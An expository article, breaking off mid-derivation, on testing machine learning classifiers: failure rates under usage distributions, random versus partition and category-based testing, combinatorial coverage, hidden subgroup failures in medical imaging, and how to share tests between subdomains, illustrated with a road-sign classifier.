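# Testing machine learning systems: random, partition and category-based methods, and how much confidence they give

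## What testing is for, and the terms it uses

Software testing means running a system on chosen inputs and comparing what it does with what it should do. The chosen inputs are a tiny fraction of the possible ones. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers with 256 possible values each, so there are about 10^7398 different images of that size. Most are noise that no camera would record, but the rest are still too many to run, or for people to label with the right answers. The same holds for ordinary programs. In *The Art of Software Testing*, Glenford Myers takes it as given that complete testing is impossible, and asks which subset of the possible tests is likely to detect the most errors.

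A few hundred or a few thousand tests therefore have to represent all the cases that aren't tested. How well they do this depends on how the tester chose them and what the tester wants to conclude. Software engineers have argued over both since the late 1970s, at first for hand-written programs. The same questions now arise for neural networks, whose behaviour comes from numerical values, called weights, that a training procedure sets from examples.

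### Failures, and how often they happen

The input domain of a system is the set of all inputs it could receive. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) treats a specification as a set of input-output pairs that together describe the allowed behaviour. By its definition, a program fails on an input if the specification covers that input and the program does not produce an output paired with it. On an input outside the specification, the program may do anything, even run for ever, without failing.

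A failure is an observable event. A fault, or bug, is the supposed cause of the failure in the code, and is much harder to identify. Frankl and colleagues point out that programmers identify a fault by the change that made the failure go away, though many other changes would have done the same. Two teams debugging the same program could therefore list different faults. For this reason, much of the theory of testing is based on counting failing inputs instead of faults, which suits neural networks because nobody can point to a faulty line of code in them.

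The failure rate, written θ, is the probability that an input drawn from a stated distribution makes the system fail. For a finite input domain,

θ = Σ P(x) · F(x),

where the sum runs over all inputs x, P(x) is the probability of x, and F(x) is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it does not. The choice of P matters a great deal. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, a synthesis of research on how to share out tests, give every input the same probability, so θ is simply the number of failing inputs divided by the number of inputs. People who depend on a system usually care more about the usage distribution, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in real use. Software engineers call it the operational profile.

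When P is the usage distribution, θ depends on how the software is used as well as on the software itself. Two people can run the same program and see failures at different rates, because one often sends it inputs it gets wrong and the other rarely does. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) argues from this that a reliability claim has to name the users and the conditions of use.

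Nobody can write down a probability for every possible image, so testers describe usage by kinds of input. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), a paper on systems that combine several language models, divides inputs into disjoint parts, called subdomains, and gives each part a probability. An invented classifier that reads road signs from a car's camera illustrates this, and later examples reuse its numbers.

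| Kind of image | Share of images in use | Share of these on which the classifier fails |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 90% | 0.1% |
| Rain | 9% | 1% |
| Night | 1% | 20% |

Weighting each failure rate by its share of use gives θ = 0.90 × 0.001 + 0.09 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.0038, or 0.38%. A real tester would not know the values in the last column and would run tests to find them.

To count failures, a tester needs an oracle, which decides whether an output is correct. For road signs, the oracle is usually a person who looks at the image and records which sign it shows, but it can also be a rule or a second system. Zhao distinguishes a failure from the oracle's judgement, since an oracle can accept a wrong output or reject a correct one. Often no cheap and reliable oracle exists, which testers call the oracle problem. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*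 (2026) gives machine learning components as an example of where this problem occurs.

Where a test oracle is missing, developers increasingly use a language model to write one or act as one. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, reviewed studies of this approach and found that just over half reach a verdict without a specification. Such an oracle can work where nobody has written down what correct behaviour is, but a developer who disputes its verdict has little to check it against.

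### Three ways to choose the tests

In random testing, the tester draws inputs independently from one distribution over the whole input domain. That distribution can vary. For example, a tester could sample images from the logs of cars on the road, which show ordinary driving, or choose each pixel value at random, which produces almost nothing but noise. Praise or criticism of random testing therefore means little unless we know which distribution it refers to.

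In partition testing, the tester divides the input domain into disjoint subdomains and draws tests from each. Chen and colleagues treat how to divide the domain and how many tests to give each subdomain as separate decisions. The division can follow the specification or the structure of the code. Hamlet and Taylor (1990) observe in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* that it can even follow a programmer's private worries.

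Category-based testing is partition testing in which each subdomain is a combination of described properties, such as rain at night or a clear day with a partly hidden sign. It comes from the category-partition method that Ostrand and Balcer published in 1988, in which the tester takes the relevant properties from the specification.

Partition testing relies on inputs in the same subdomain behaving alike. Hamlet and Taylor call a subdomain homogeneous if all its inputs pass or all of them fail. One test then shows the result for the whole subdomain. The night images in the road-sign example are not homogeneous, because a fifth of them fail. A tester who tried only one could easily pick an image that passes and wrongly conclude that they all do.

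### Finding failures and assessing reliability

Testers sometimes want to find failures so that developers can repair the system, and sometimes want to know how reliable it already is. Frankl and colleagues call the first debug testing and the second operational testing, which Zhao calls acceptance testing. In operational testing, testers run the system on the inputs it would receive in use and watch for failures. Zhao compares debug testing to a driving instructor making a pupil repeat the manoeuvres that go badly, and acceptance testing to an examiner following a set protocol to decide whether the pupil may drive alone.

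Suppose a tester suspects that the road-sign classifier does worse in the dark and builds a test set entirely from night images. The set is excellent for debugging, because the classifier fails on one image in five and the developers soon have plenty of failures to study. But it is badly misleading as a measure of reliability, since the tester would report a failure rate of about 20% for a system that fails on 0.38% of the images it receives in use. A test set that follows real use can give a fair estimate of θ, but only about one in a hundred of its images is taken at night, so it may reveal very few failures for the developers to fix.

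The number of bugs found is also a poor measure of how much the software has improved. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of running, on average. By Zhao's rough arithmetic, removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2.

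Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) made the same complaint about neural networks in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*. Much testing of networks looked for adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly so that the network gets them wrong. The search methods ignored the usage distribution, and the researchers warned that testers were likely to waste their budget on inputs that were unrealistic or very rare in operation.

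Tests should not simply copy real use. The usage distribution is often unknown for a new product, and Chen and colleagues note that it can shift over time and differ between users. Frequency is also a crude measure of importance. Frankl and colleagues acknowledge that they weigh a bug only by how much it contributes to unreliability, without considering the consequences of failure. Misreading a stop sign at night may kill someone, even if night images are rare. Hamlet and Taylor, who otherwise criticize partition testing, argue that it is the only way to look for catastrophic failures, because these can be so rare that ordinary use reveals them too late.

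Most practitioners favoured debug testing. When Frankl and colleagues wrote, only a small minority of industrial organisations tested by simulating normal operation. The Cleanroom development method, by contrast, generally did without debug testing, and the testing author Boris Beizer attacked it for leading to false confidence. Frankl and colleagues judged the empirical studies on both sides inconclusive.

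One set of tests can both find failures and estimate accuracy if the tester plans for it. The tester may draw night images far more often than they occur in use, provided the analysis gives each night result proportionally less weight. Statisticians call this importance sampling. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (2021), a paper on estimating the accuracy of neural networks, similarly argues that a strategy of looking for failures can also yield accurate and stable estimates. Without the weighting, the pass rate on tests chosen to find failures is not a reliable estimate of accuracy in use.

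Finding failures and estimating accuracy can favour different ways of choosing inputs. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) compared selection methods on 17 models that classify program code. Measures of the model's uncertainty about its answer were effective for finding failures early, while measures based on its internal representation of the input were more robust for estimating accuracy. Results varied a good deal between tasks and models, so these are only tendencies.

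### How the dispute began

Chen and colleagues trace the debate over random testing to a disagreement between two books. In *Software reliability* (1978), Thayer, Lipow and Nelson recommended random testing for the final testing of a program. A year later, Myers called it "probably the poorest" methodology of test design. The third edition of Myers's textbook still ranks random-input testing as "the least effective methodology of all".

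The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to. Myers defined testing as running a program with the intent of finding errors, and he judged methods by the errors they were likely to find. Final testing comes when debugging is largely over and somebody has to decide whether the program is good enough to release. A method that does poorly at finding errors could still work well for making that decision.

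In *An Evaluation of Random Testing*, Duran and Ntafos (1984) used simulations and experiments to compare random testing with partition testing. As their form of partition testing they used path testing, which groups together inputs that take the same route through the code. They compared the methods by detection probability, the chance that a set of tests reveals at least one failure. Partition testing did only slightly better, which surprised many people because random testing makes almost no use of what the tester knows about the program.

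Detection probability is a measure suited to debugging. It gives the same credit for exposing a failure that every user meets daily as for one that nobody will ever meet. Frankl and colleagues therefore objected that it tells us little about how reliable a program is after repairs, and they showed that the method most likely to find failures can leave a program less reliable than another method would.

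### What changes when the system is learned

All of this work assumed a program with a specification. A road-sign classifier has no full specification, because nobody can define a picture of a stop sign in terms of pixels. If somebody could, there would be little reason to train a network. *Scalability and Maintainability Challenges and Solutions in Machine Learning* (2025), a literature review, also attributes part of the difficulty to systems being derived from training data instead of predefined rules. Without a full specification, the strict definition of failure needs a substitute. Asgari and colleagues use the common one, counting a failure whenever the model's output differs from a human expert's label for the input, although such labels can be wrong too.

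Labels also cost money. A program that sorts numbers can check its own output, so a thousand more tests cost almost nothing. But Asgari and colleagues note that a tester may need a security analyst to judge whether a model has correctly spotted a security hole. Testers often have plenty of inputs but few labels, so the size of a test set depends on how many labels the budget allows. This weakens one early argument for random testing. Duran and Ntafos thought random testing was likely to cost less per fault found when dividing up the input domain took substantial effort. When every extra test needs an expert, it may be better to spend the time dividing the domain well than running more random tests.

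People also expect different things of ordinary programs and classifiers. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) lists, among the reasons for debug testing of ordinary software, the belief that a program is a product of logic and should be correct in all contexts. Hamlet and Taylor accordingly pictured failures as needles in a haystack. Nobody expects a classifier to have a failure rate of zero. The code models in the study by Asgari and colleagues had accuracies between 0.42 and 0.99, so even the best of them got about one input in a hundred wrong. The tester already knows that such a model fails somewhere and needs to find out how often it fails and on which inputs.

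Finally, the branches in an ordinary program's code show where it treats inputs differently, and path testing uses them to divide the inputs into subdomains. A typical image classifier performs the same sequence of multiplications and additions on every image, and only the numbers change, so path testing would put every image into a single subdomain. The tester has to divide the images by something else, such as the weather in the scene or the values that arise inside the network, and has no guarantee that this will separate the images the network gets wrong from those it gets right.

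## Dividing the possible inputs into categories

Partition testing requires testers to divide the input domain before testing. Testers had done this since the earliest days of computing, but for a long time they had no systematic method. Ostrand and Balcer (1988) offered one for ordinary programs in *The Category-Partition Method for Specifying and Generating Functional Tests*. Much of their method also works for learned systems.

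### The category-partition method

The tester takes one function of the program at a time and lists the parameters and environment conditions that could affect it. Parameters are the inputs that a user or another program supplies, and environment conditions describe the state of the system when the function runs. The tester then reads the specification and marks every phrase about how a property of a parameter or environment condition changes the function's behaviour. Each such property becomes a category.

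Next, the tester splits each category into choices, which are sets of values that the program should treat alike. For a program that sorts lists, the length of the list is a category, and the choices might be 0, 1, 2 to 100, and over 100. Testers pick the choices mostly from experience of where programmers make mistakes. A tester who knows that the program reserves memory in blocks of 256 might prefer lengths below, at and above 256.

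A test frame combines choices from different categories, normally one from each. The tester turns a frame into a test by picking a specific value for each choice.

Ostrand and Balcer demonstrated the method on a command called "find", which prints the lines of a file that contain a given pattern. They used seven categories, such as the length of the pattern and whether the file exists. Each category had two to four choices, and combining them gave 1,944 frames. Many were impossible, such as those with an empty pattern that contains several blanks. Adding constraints on which choices can occur together cut the number to 678.

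That was still too many for such a simple command. If the file doesn't exist, the command gives the same error whatever the pattern, so one test of a missing file is enough. Marking four choices of this kind left 125 frames. The tester can also decide that an unusual or redundant choice deserves only one test, and three such decisions reduced the total to 40. Unlike the removal of impossible frames, this last step leaves out tests that could be run, in order to stay within the testing budget.

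A software team tried the method on part of a programming environment with about 35,000 statements of code. One engineer wrote test specifications for 91 procedures in roughly three weeks, and the team produced 1,022 test cases. They found 39 bugs. An independent group then tested the system and reported 61 more problems, 19 of which were faults in the implementation. The team had therefore found 39 of at least 58 faults, about two-thirds. Nobody ran another method on the same code at the same stage, so we can't tell whether another way of dividing the inputs would have done better.

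### Categories for the road-sign classifier

The earlier example divided road-sign images into clear day, rain and night. This is too crude, because a rainy night belongs to two of the three. The category-partition method avoids the problem by treating weather and light as separate categories. A tester might use these five:

| Category | Choices |
|---|---|
| Weather | clear, rain, fog, snow |
| Light | daylight, dusk or dawn, night with street lamps, night without |
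| Main defect of the sign | none, dirt, fading, partly hidden |
| Distance | under 10 m, 10–30 m, 30–60 m, over 60 m |
| Main source of glare | none, low sun, headlights, wet road |

The classifier has no specification for the tester to mark up, so the tester has to get the relevant properties of the inputs from drivers, engineers and records of past mistakes. Such a list is easier to dispute than one taken from a specification, and it is harder to tell when it is complete.

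Some constraints also apply to a neural network. A low sun can't shine at night, which rules out 128 of the 1,024 combinations and leaves 896. But the shortcut for missing files has no equivalent. The "find" command stops when it cannot open the file, so the pattern no longer matters. A neural network never stops early like this, and the state of the sign may still affect its output in fog, for example. The tester therefore has fewer good reasons to drop combinations.

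The classification-tree method, which Grimm and Grochtmann introduced in 1993, puts the same information in a diagram. Each property is a branch, which the tester can split further. Under "partly hidden", for example, the tester could add leaves, snow and a parked lorry. These choices exist only under "partly hidden", so the tester doesn't need a separate constraint to stop a fully visible sign from having leaves in front of it. A tester using the category-partition method has to write such dependencies as restrictions. Neither method comes with a rule for choosing the properties, and newcomers to classification trees tend to include too many. Chen and colleagues count both methods among those that produce disjoint subdomains.

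### Covering combinations with fewer tests

The number of combinations is the product of the number of choices in each category. Five categories with four choices each give 4^5 = 1,024 combinations, and ten such categories give over a million. If the tester also distinguishes forty types of sign, the 1,024 combinations become 40,960. Labelling even one image for each combination is expensive, and finding a photograph of a faded sign in unlit fog may be even harder.

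Combinatorial testing saves effort by covering every combination of a few properties instead of every combination of all of them. Suppose that there are only three categories with two choices each. They have eight combinations, but four tests are enough to cover every pair of choices:

| Test | Weather | Light | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | clear | day | clean |
| 2 | clear | night | dirty |
| 3 | rain | day | dirty |
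| 4 | rain | night | clean |

Any two columns contain all four pairs of values. If the classifier always fails on rainy nights, test 4 will reveal it, but if it fails only on dirty signs on rainy nights, all four tests will pass.

A set of tests that includes every combination of choices from any t categories is called a covering array of strength t. If each combination also appears equally often, it is an orthogonal array. The five road-sign categories form 10 pairs, each with 16 combinations of choices, for a total of 160. One test covers 10 of these, so at least 16 tests are necessary, and an orthogonal array of exactly 16 tests exists. For triples of categories, there are 640 combinations, again 10 per test, and an orthogonal array of 64 tests covers them all. Testing every combination of all five categories would take 1,024 tests.

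Constraints complicate this result a little. In the 16-row array, two rows combine a low sun with night, one with street lamps and one without. Neither image can exist, but each row also covered nine other pairs, which the tester now has to cover in additional tests.

The saving is useful only if failures depend on few properties at a time. There is good evidence that they do in ordinary software. Richard Kuhn and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) examined failure reports from several kinds of software, including medical devices, a web browser and a web server. One or two factors triggered most of the failures, and no failure required more than six. A likely reason is that a faulty branch in a program usually depends on one or two conditions. A neural network has no such branches, so the assumption needs separate evidence there.

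*TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) provides some favourable evidence. It measures how often a classifier stays correct when a program alters its inputs, for example by blurring, scaling or changing the contrast of images. With three kinds of change at six levels each, including no change, there are 216 combinations. One leaves the image alone, 15 involve one change, 75 involve two and 125 involve all three. If the changes acted independently, a tester could multiply the classifier's success rates under each change. For example, a classifier that stays correct on 90%, 80% and 70% of images under the three changes separately would stay correct on 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% under all three together.

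Changes often interact, however, so Arif and colleagues trained a second model on the results for one and two changes to predict the results for three and four. On five image and language tasks, its estimates of overall robustness were off by less than 7%, and the method needed 60–80% fewer runs of the classifier. Tests of pairs therefore provided much of the information needed to estimate average performance under three or four changes.

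The evidence is less encouraging for individual inputs. In *M³-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) tested four models that answer questions about pictures. They altered the pictures in five ways, such as blur and noise, and the questions in five ways, such as typing errors, each at four strengths. This gave each question 40 tests with a single change and 400 that changed both the picture and the question. On two Qwen models, 26–29% of the questions that passed all 40 single-change tests failed at least one of the 400 joint tests.

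Each of these questions usually failed on very few combinations, so fewer than 0.6% of the joint tests failed. In one case, a model answered correctly when only the picture was slightly blurred, and when only the question was changed to include errors like those of a bad scan. With both changes together, its answer went from black to brown. The model had passed all 25 combinations of changes at full strength, which many testers would take as proof that the milder combinations were safe.

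Wan and Wang also tried pairwise covering arrays on these questions. The four factors were the kind and strength of the picture change and the kind and strength of the text change. The smallest array has 25 tests, because it must include all 25 pairings of a kind of picture change with a kind of text change. Those tests found only 53–57% of the vulnerable questions. With the same number of tests, starting with the strongest changes found 65–68%, and ordering them by where other models had failed found about 80%. Random variation explains little of this, since about 90% of the failures recurred when the researchers reran the tests.

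The two studies are compatible, because an estimate of average robustness can be quite good and still miss rare failures. An estimate with an error of several percentage points would not reveal a joint failure rate of 0.6%. For the road-sign classifier, the 16-row array is a reasonable way to look for broad weaknesses, but passing it is little evidence that a particular sign is safe in all conditions.

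### Where categories for models come from

Developers of automated driving describe a system's operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which it should work, such as types of road, weather, speed and time of day. The category-partition method needs a specification, and this domain is the closest thing a road-sign classifier has to one. Under Frankl and colleagues' definition of failure, a system cannot fail on an input outside its specification, so a developer who excludes snow from the domain lowers the failure rate without improving the classifier.

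Photographs of every condition are hard to collect, so testers often create them by altering ordinary ones. Arif and colleagues mention CURE-TSD, a set of such alterations made for traffic sign recognition. Adding artificial fog doesn't change which sign the image shows, so testers can reuse the original label instead of paying for a new one. However, they can only cover conditions that software can imitate.

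For language systems, Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues proposed a grid called CheckList in 2020. Its rows are capabilities, such as handling negation or recognizing names, and its columns are three types of test. In a minimum functionality test, the tester writes simple cases with known answers, such as "The food was not good" for a system that judges whether reviews are positive. An invariance test changes something that shouldn't matter, such as the name of a city, and checks that the answer stays the same, so it needs no label. A directional test makes a change with a predictable effect. For example, adding a complaint to a review should not make the system judge it more positive. Only the rows divide the inputs, since the columns describe the oracle.

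Chatbot safety tests sort prompts by type of harm. Version 1.0 of AILuminate, a benchmark released by the industry consortium MLCommons in December 2024, used twelve hazard categories, including violent crimes, self-harm, privacy and defamation. These categories describe what a bad answer could lead to, which matters to people deciding whether to release a model. But they may not separate the prompts a model handles badly from those it handles well. If a certain way of phrasing a request gets past a model's safeguards, it may do so for violence, privacy and defamation alike. The phrasing would then be a more useful category than any of those three hazards.

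Testers can also divide inputs by the outputs they should produce. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, describes LV-CIT, a method for classifiers that assign several labels to one image. LV-CIT applies combinatorial testing to the labels, so that the test set includes every combination of a chosen number of label values.

### A good average that hid a bad subgroup

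A medical imaging study shows what can happen when a property is missing from the list. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a network that looks for signs of disease in chest X-rays. One of its tasks was to detect pneumothorax, a lung collapse caused by air between the lung and the chest wall. They scored the network by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random image with the condition above a random image without the condition. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

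The network's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87, in line with published results. A radiologist then reviewed its mistakes and noticed that many of the cases it missed had no chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. When the images were divided by this property, the AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The average looked good because 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain. But those patients were already receiving treatment, and pneumothorax can be fatal if untreated.

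The same thing happened on a smaller scale with hip fractures. A network detected 98.1% of them overall but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, which a doctor is most likely to want help with. Subtle fractures made up 38 of the 643 in the test set.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared three ways of finding such subgroups. Experts can list the important ones in advance and label the test images accordingly. This is essentially the category-partition method, and it misses any subgroup the experts forget. They can also look through the model's mistakes for patterns, as the radiologist did with the drains, though they may not recognize a rare pattern. Or they can have an algorithm group the images by learned features, which are the network's internal representation of the images, and compare the groups' error rates.

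They tried the last approach with k-means, a simple algorithm that groups similar items. It worked well on the pneumothorax images, where drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error group and 84% of those in the low-error group. But it hardly separated the known subgroups in X-rays of bones and joints.

According to *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology*, results for separate subsets are an important requirement for clinical approval by the US Food and Drug Administration. The paper adds that the test set must record the properties that identify each subset. However, *Beyond Metadata* (2026) warns that clinically relevant failures do not always follow the properties that developers have recorded.

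### How often automatic searches succeed

The search for bad subgroups has since become a field of its own. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines its target, an error slice, as a group S for which

average loss in S > average loss over all inputs + ε,

where the loss measures how wrong the model is and ε is a threshold that the tester sets. The group should also be coherent, so that a person can understand what its members have in common. Without this second condition, a tester could simply collect all the failures and call them a group.

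In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) applied such a search to large collections of chest X-rays and skin images. They described each image by features from CLIP, a general model trained on pictures and captions, and sorted the images into 15 groups using these features and the classifier's predictions. On the X-rays, they consistently found groups with an accuracy below 60%, while most groups were around 90%. Dividing the images by recorded properties such as age and sex produced no groups with accuracy this low.

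One group of skin images contained 721 harmless lesions and 17 malignant ones. The classifier was right on only 5% of the images, so it must have called nearly all of the harmless lesions malignant. Such a high error rate in a group this large is unlikely to be due to chance. But the groups of X-rays did not match the recorded properties well, so a tester who found such a group would still have to work out what its images had in common before collecting more like them.

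In real data nobody knows the complete list of bad subgroups, so researchers measure success on datasets where they know some in advance. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) used four such datasets, each with two known bad subgroups. In Waterbirds, for instance, the network tends to rely on the background, so it has trouble with land birds in front of water and water birds in front of land. For each known subgroup, they took the best-matching group a method found and checked how many of that group's ten most typical images belonged to the subgroup. The table gives the average share.

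| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA (faces) | MetaShift (cats and dogs) | MNIST-Sum (digits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| GEORGE | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| HiBug2 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Spotlight | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| k-means | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| CB-SLICE | 0.78–0.83 | 0.84–0.92 | 0.82–0.91 | 0.95–1.00 |

The first five rows are for ordinary networks. CB-SLICE works only on concept bottleneck models, which first predict properties that people have named, such as the colour of a wing, and then derive the answer from those. It did much better, but somebody has to label the properties, and Konforti and colleagues expect it to do worse if the labels are noisy or incomplete. Even the lower scores are somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the known answer to pick the best-matching group. In practice, a tester would have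 to choose from up to 20 groups without knowing the answer.

*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests one reason it is difficult to group inputs by a network's own features. Training encourages a network to ignore differences that don't affect the answer, such as the settings of the X-ray machine. If such a difference causes failures, the features may contain little information about it. Bissoto and colleagues took their features from a separate model partly to capture such differences.

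A search can also find subgroups whose error rates differ only by chance. A tester who tries 41 properties unrelated to the errors, and accepts any pattern that chance would produce at most one time in twenty, should expect about two false discoveries. To guard against this, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, shuffle each property's labels among the examples to see how large a difference arises by chance. They then check the patterns with larger differences on examples they had set aside.

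Repantis and colleagues confirmed six patterns in a language model's errors on a test they built, in which some questions required the model to look up more tables than others. They confirmed none on samples from two public benchmarks, but those samples had only 150 and 115 questions, so the errors there may still have followed patterns. When they simulated audits of the same sizes and made errors 5 to 15 percentage points more common in one group of questions, they confirmed the difference less than 10% of the time. For the larger benchmark sample, the difference had to reach about 36 points before they confirmed it in 80% of simulations.

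It would be hard to find the road-sign classifier's weakness at night with such a search, because a random sample of 150 images from the road would contain only one or two taken at night. The tester would need a much larger sample or a reason to suspect beforehand that the classifier does poorly in the dark, in which case night would already be a category.

### What a division leaves out

Testers can only define categories for properties they have thought of. For example, some electronic road signs flicker too fast for people to notice, and a camera can catch them with half their lamps off. Without a category for this, these signs are scattered among the other categories, and the results for every category may look good even if the system fails on these signs. Automatic grouping helps only if the test set contains enough of these images and the features used for grouping reflect the effect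 of the flicker.

Other inputs fit more than one category, or none. Drizzle lies somewhere between clear weather and rain. A sign can be both dirty and faded, so the table above classifies signs by their main defect, though two people may disagree about which defect that is. Language inputs are even harder to categorize. If a user hints at revenge while asking for a former partner's address, the request belongs under both privacy and violent crime. The tester needs a rule for such cases, because counting an input twice gives it too much weight in the failure rate and leaving it out gives it none.

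A category called "other" at least accounts for the inputs that fit none of the named categories. Suppose the named categories make up 98% of the images in use and the classifier fails on 0.38% of those. If nobody tests the remaining 2%, the classifier could be right or wrong on all of them, so its overall failure rate could be anywhere from 0.37% to 2.37%.

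## Sharing out the tests between categories

After dividing the input domain, the tester decides how many tests each subdomain gets. The category-partition method gives every frame one test, so a rare kind of input gets as much testing as a common one. To imitate real use, a tester would give most of the tests to the common kinds. Researchers have compared such rules mainly by detection probability, the chance that at least one test fails.

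### The two detection probabilities

Suppose a tester draws n inputs independently from the whole input domain of a system with failure rate θ. Each test passes with probability 1 − θ, so all n pass with probability (1 − θ)^n. The detection probability of random testing is therefore

1 − (1 − θ)^n.

For partition testing, let k be the number of subdomains, θi the failure rate within subdomain i, and ni the number of tests there. The ni add up to n, so that both methods use the same number of tests. Partition testing misses every failure only if all the tests in all the subdomains pass, so its detection probability is

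1 − ∏(1 − θi)^ni,

where ∏ means that the k factors are multiplied together.

In the road-sign example, clear days make up 90% of the images, rain 9% and night 1%. The classifier fails on 0.1% of the clear-day images, 1% of the rain images and 20% of the night images, or 0.38% overall. The table compares three ways of using 300 tests. Its last column shows the results if the failure rates are instead 0.4% on clear days and 0.1% in rain and at night, which gives almost the same overall rate, 0.37%.

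| Method | Clear day | Rain | Night | Detection probability | If clear days are worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | about 270 | about 27 | about 3 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Proportional allocation | 270 | 27 | 3 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Equal allocation | 100 | 100 | 100 | almost 1 | 0.45 |

Equal allocation does extremely well when the classifier is weak at night, because a hundred night images produce about 20 failures. When the classifier is weakest on clear days, the same allocation does much worse than random testing, because it uses two-thirds of the tests on images that rarely cause failures.

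Proportional allocation barely differs from random testing. Both find 1.14 failures on average with the original failure rates. However, about one random sample in twenty contains no night images, whereas proportional allocation always includes three, so it is slightly more likely to find at least one failure.

In *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies*, Nair, James and colleagues (1998) defended partition testing against some of the earlier negative conclusions about it. They measured the strength of a partition test by the failure rate at which random testing would be equally likely to detect a failure. By this measure, equal allocation works as well as random testing would on a classifier that fails on 7.5% of its images. If clear days are the weak point, the figure is only 0.20%, about half the true failure rate.

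### Simulations that favoured random testing

Duran and Ntafos did not know the failure rates of real subdomains, so they simulated them. Each simulated program had 25 or 50 subdomains with randomly chosen shares of the inputs. Each subdomain had a 2% chance of a failure rate above 98%, and otherwise its failure rate was below 4.9%. Tests therefore nearly always passed in most subdomains and nearly always failed in a few, which seems ideal for partition testing. Partition testing used one test per subdomain, and random testing used the same total number of tests.

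When Hamlet and Taylor repeated the simulation with 25 subdomains, partition testing found a failure with probability 0.75 and random testing with probability 0.66. Running 32 random tests matched the 25 partition tests. If dividing the input domain takes more effort than running seven extra tests, random testing gets the same result with less effort.

Hamlet and Taylor also studied a simpler model, in which all k subdomains are equally likely to receive an input, each gets one test, and all the failures lie in one of them. If the overall failure rate is θ, that subdomain's failure rate is kθ. Partition testing therefore finds a failure with probability kθ, while k random tests find one with probability 1 − (1 − θ)^k. For 50 subdomains and an overall failure rate of 0.001, these probabilities are 0.050 and 0.049.

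The gap is widest when every input in the bad subdomain fails, so that kθ = 1. Partition testing is then certain to find a failure, while random testing finds one with probability 1 − (1 − 1/k)^k. As k grows, this probability falls towards 1 − 1/e, so even in the best case for partition testing, random testing is about 63% as effective. With a failure rate of 0.001, the tester would need about a thousand subdomains to get near this limit.

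Hamlet and Taylor then varied Duran and Ntafos's assumptions. They changed the number of subdomains, the number of tests in each, the proportion of bad subdomains and the range of failure rates. Partition testing did better in every variation, but random testing was always at least 80% as effective. Making the subdomains more homogeneous helped partition testing only slightly.

That 80% seems to be an average of the ratios in individual trials, which makes the difference look smaller than it was. In the most homogeneous case listed, failure rates were either above 99% or below 1%. The average probability of finding a failure was 0.49 for partition testing and 0.34 for random testing. Random testing therefore succeeded only about 70% as often, although the averaged ratio for the same case was 0.85.

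The model also had more basic weaknesses, which Hamlet and Taylor acknowledged. The average failure rate was about 4%, far too high for a program ready for release, and there was no connection between how often a subdomain occurred in use and how often it failed. A tester who gives equal numbers of tests to common and rare subdomains gains most if the rare ones fail more often, as the night images do. When Hamlet and Taylor added such a connection, the relative effectiveness of random testing fell as low as 0.77.

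Hamlet and Taylor also tested homogeneity separately, in a model with subdomains that random tests would rarely reach. Making the bad subdomains less homogeneous, by widening the range of their failure rates from 0.9–1 to 0.2–1, reduced the effectiveness of partition testing by at most 22%. They concluded that partition testing gains its advantage only by sampling more heavily where failures are likely. Finding a few subdomains with unusually high failure rates is more useful than finding many that are nearly homogeneous but unremarkable.

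This explains why equal allocation did so well on the night images. They are far from homogeneous, but their failure rate is still more than fifty times the average. But the tester has to suspect the night images in advance. Hamlet and Taylor proposed using such suspicions in what they called suspicion testing, which relied on signs of trouble during a program's development.

### A model that counts every defect

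A program can have a low failure rate and still contain serious defects that its users seldom trigger. This was one reason Hamlet distrusted any measure based on ordinary use in *Release Testing for Probable Correctness* (1985). Programmers write different parts of a large program under different conditions, so good results in a heavily used part are weak evidence about a rarely used one. Hamlet wanted instead to estimate the probability that a program has no failing inputs.

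Hamlet adapted a method from Leslie Valiant's theory of machine learning. Valiant asked how many objects must be drawn from a collection of several kinds before any kind not yet seen is likely to be rare. In Hamlet's version, each draw is a run of the program and the kind not yet seen is a failure. He and Taylor later corrected errors in Valiant's calculation and in Hamlet's own 1987 version, and used the result to compare random with partition testing.

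Suppose there are L subdomains, and the tester wants the probability of a hidden failure anywhere to be at most h. If the probability in each subdomain is p, the probability that none of them hides a failure is (1 − p)^L. The tester therefore needs

p = 1 − (1 − h)^(1/L),

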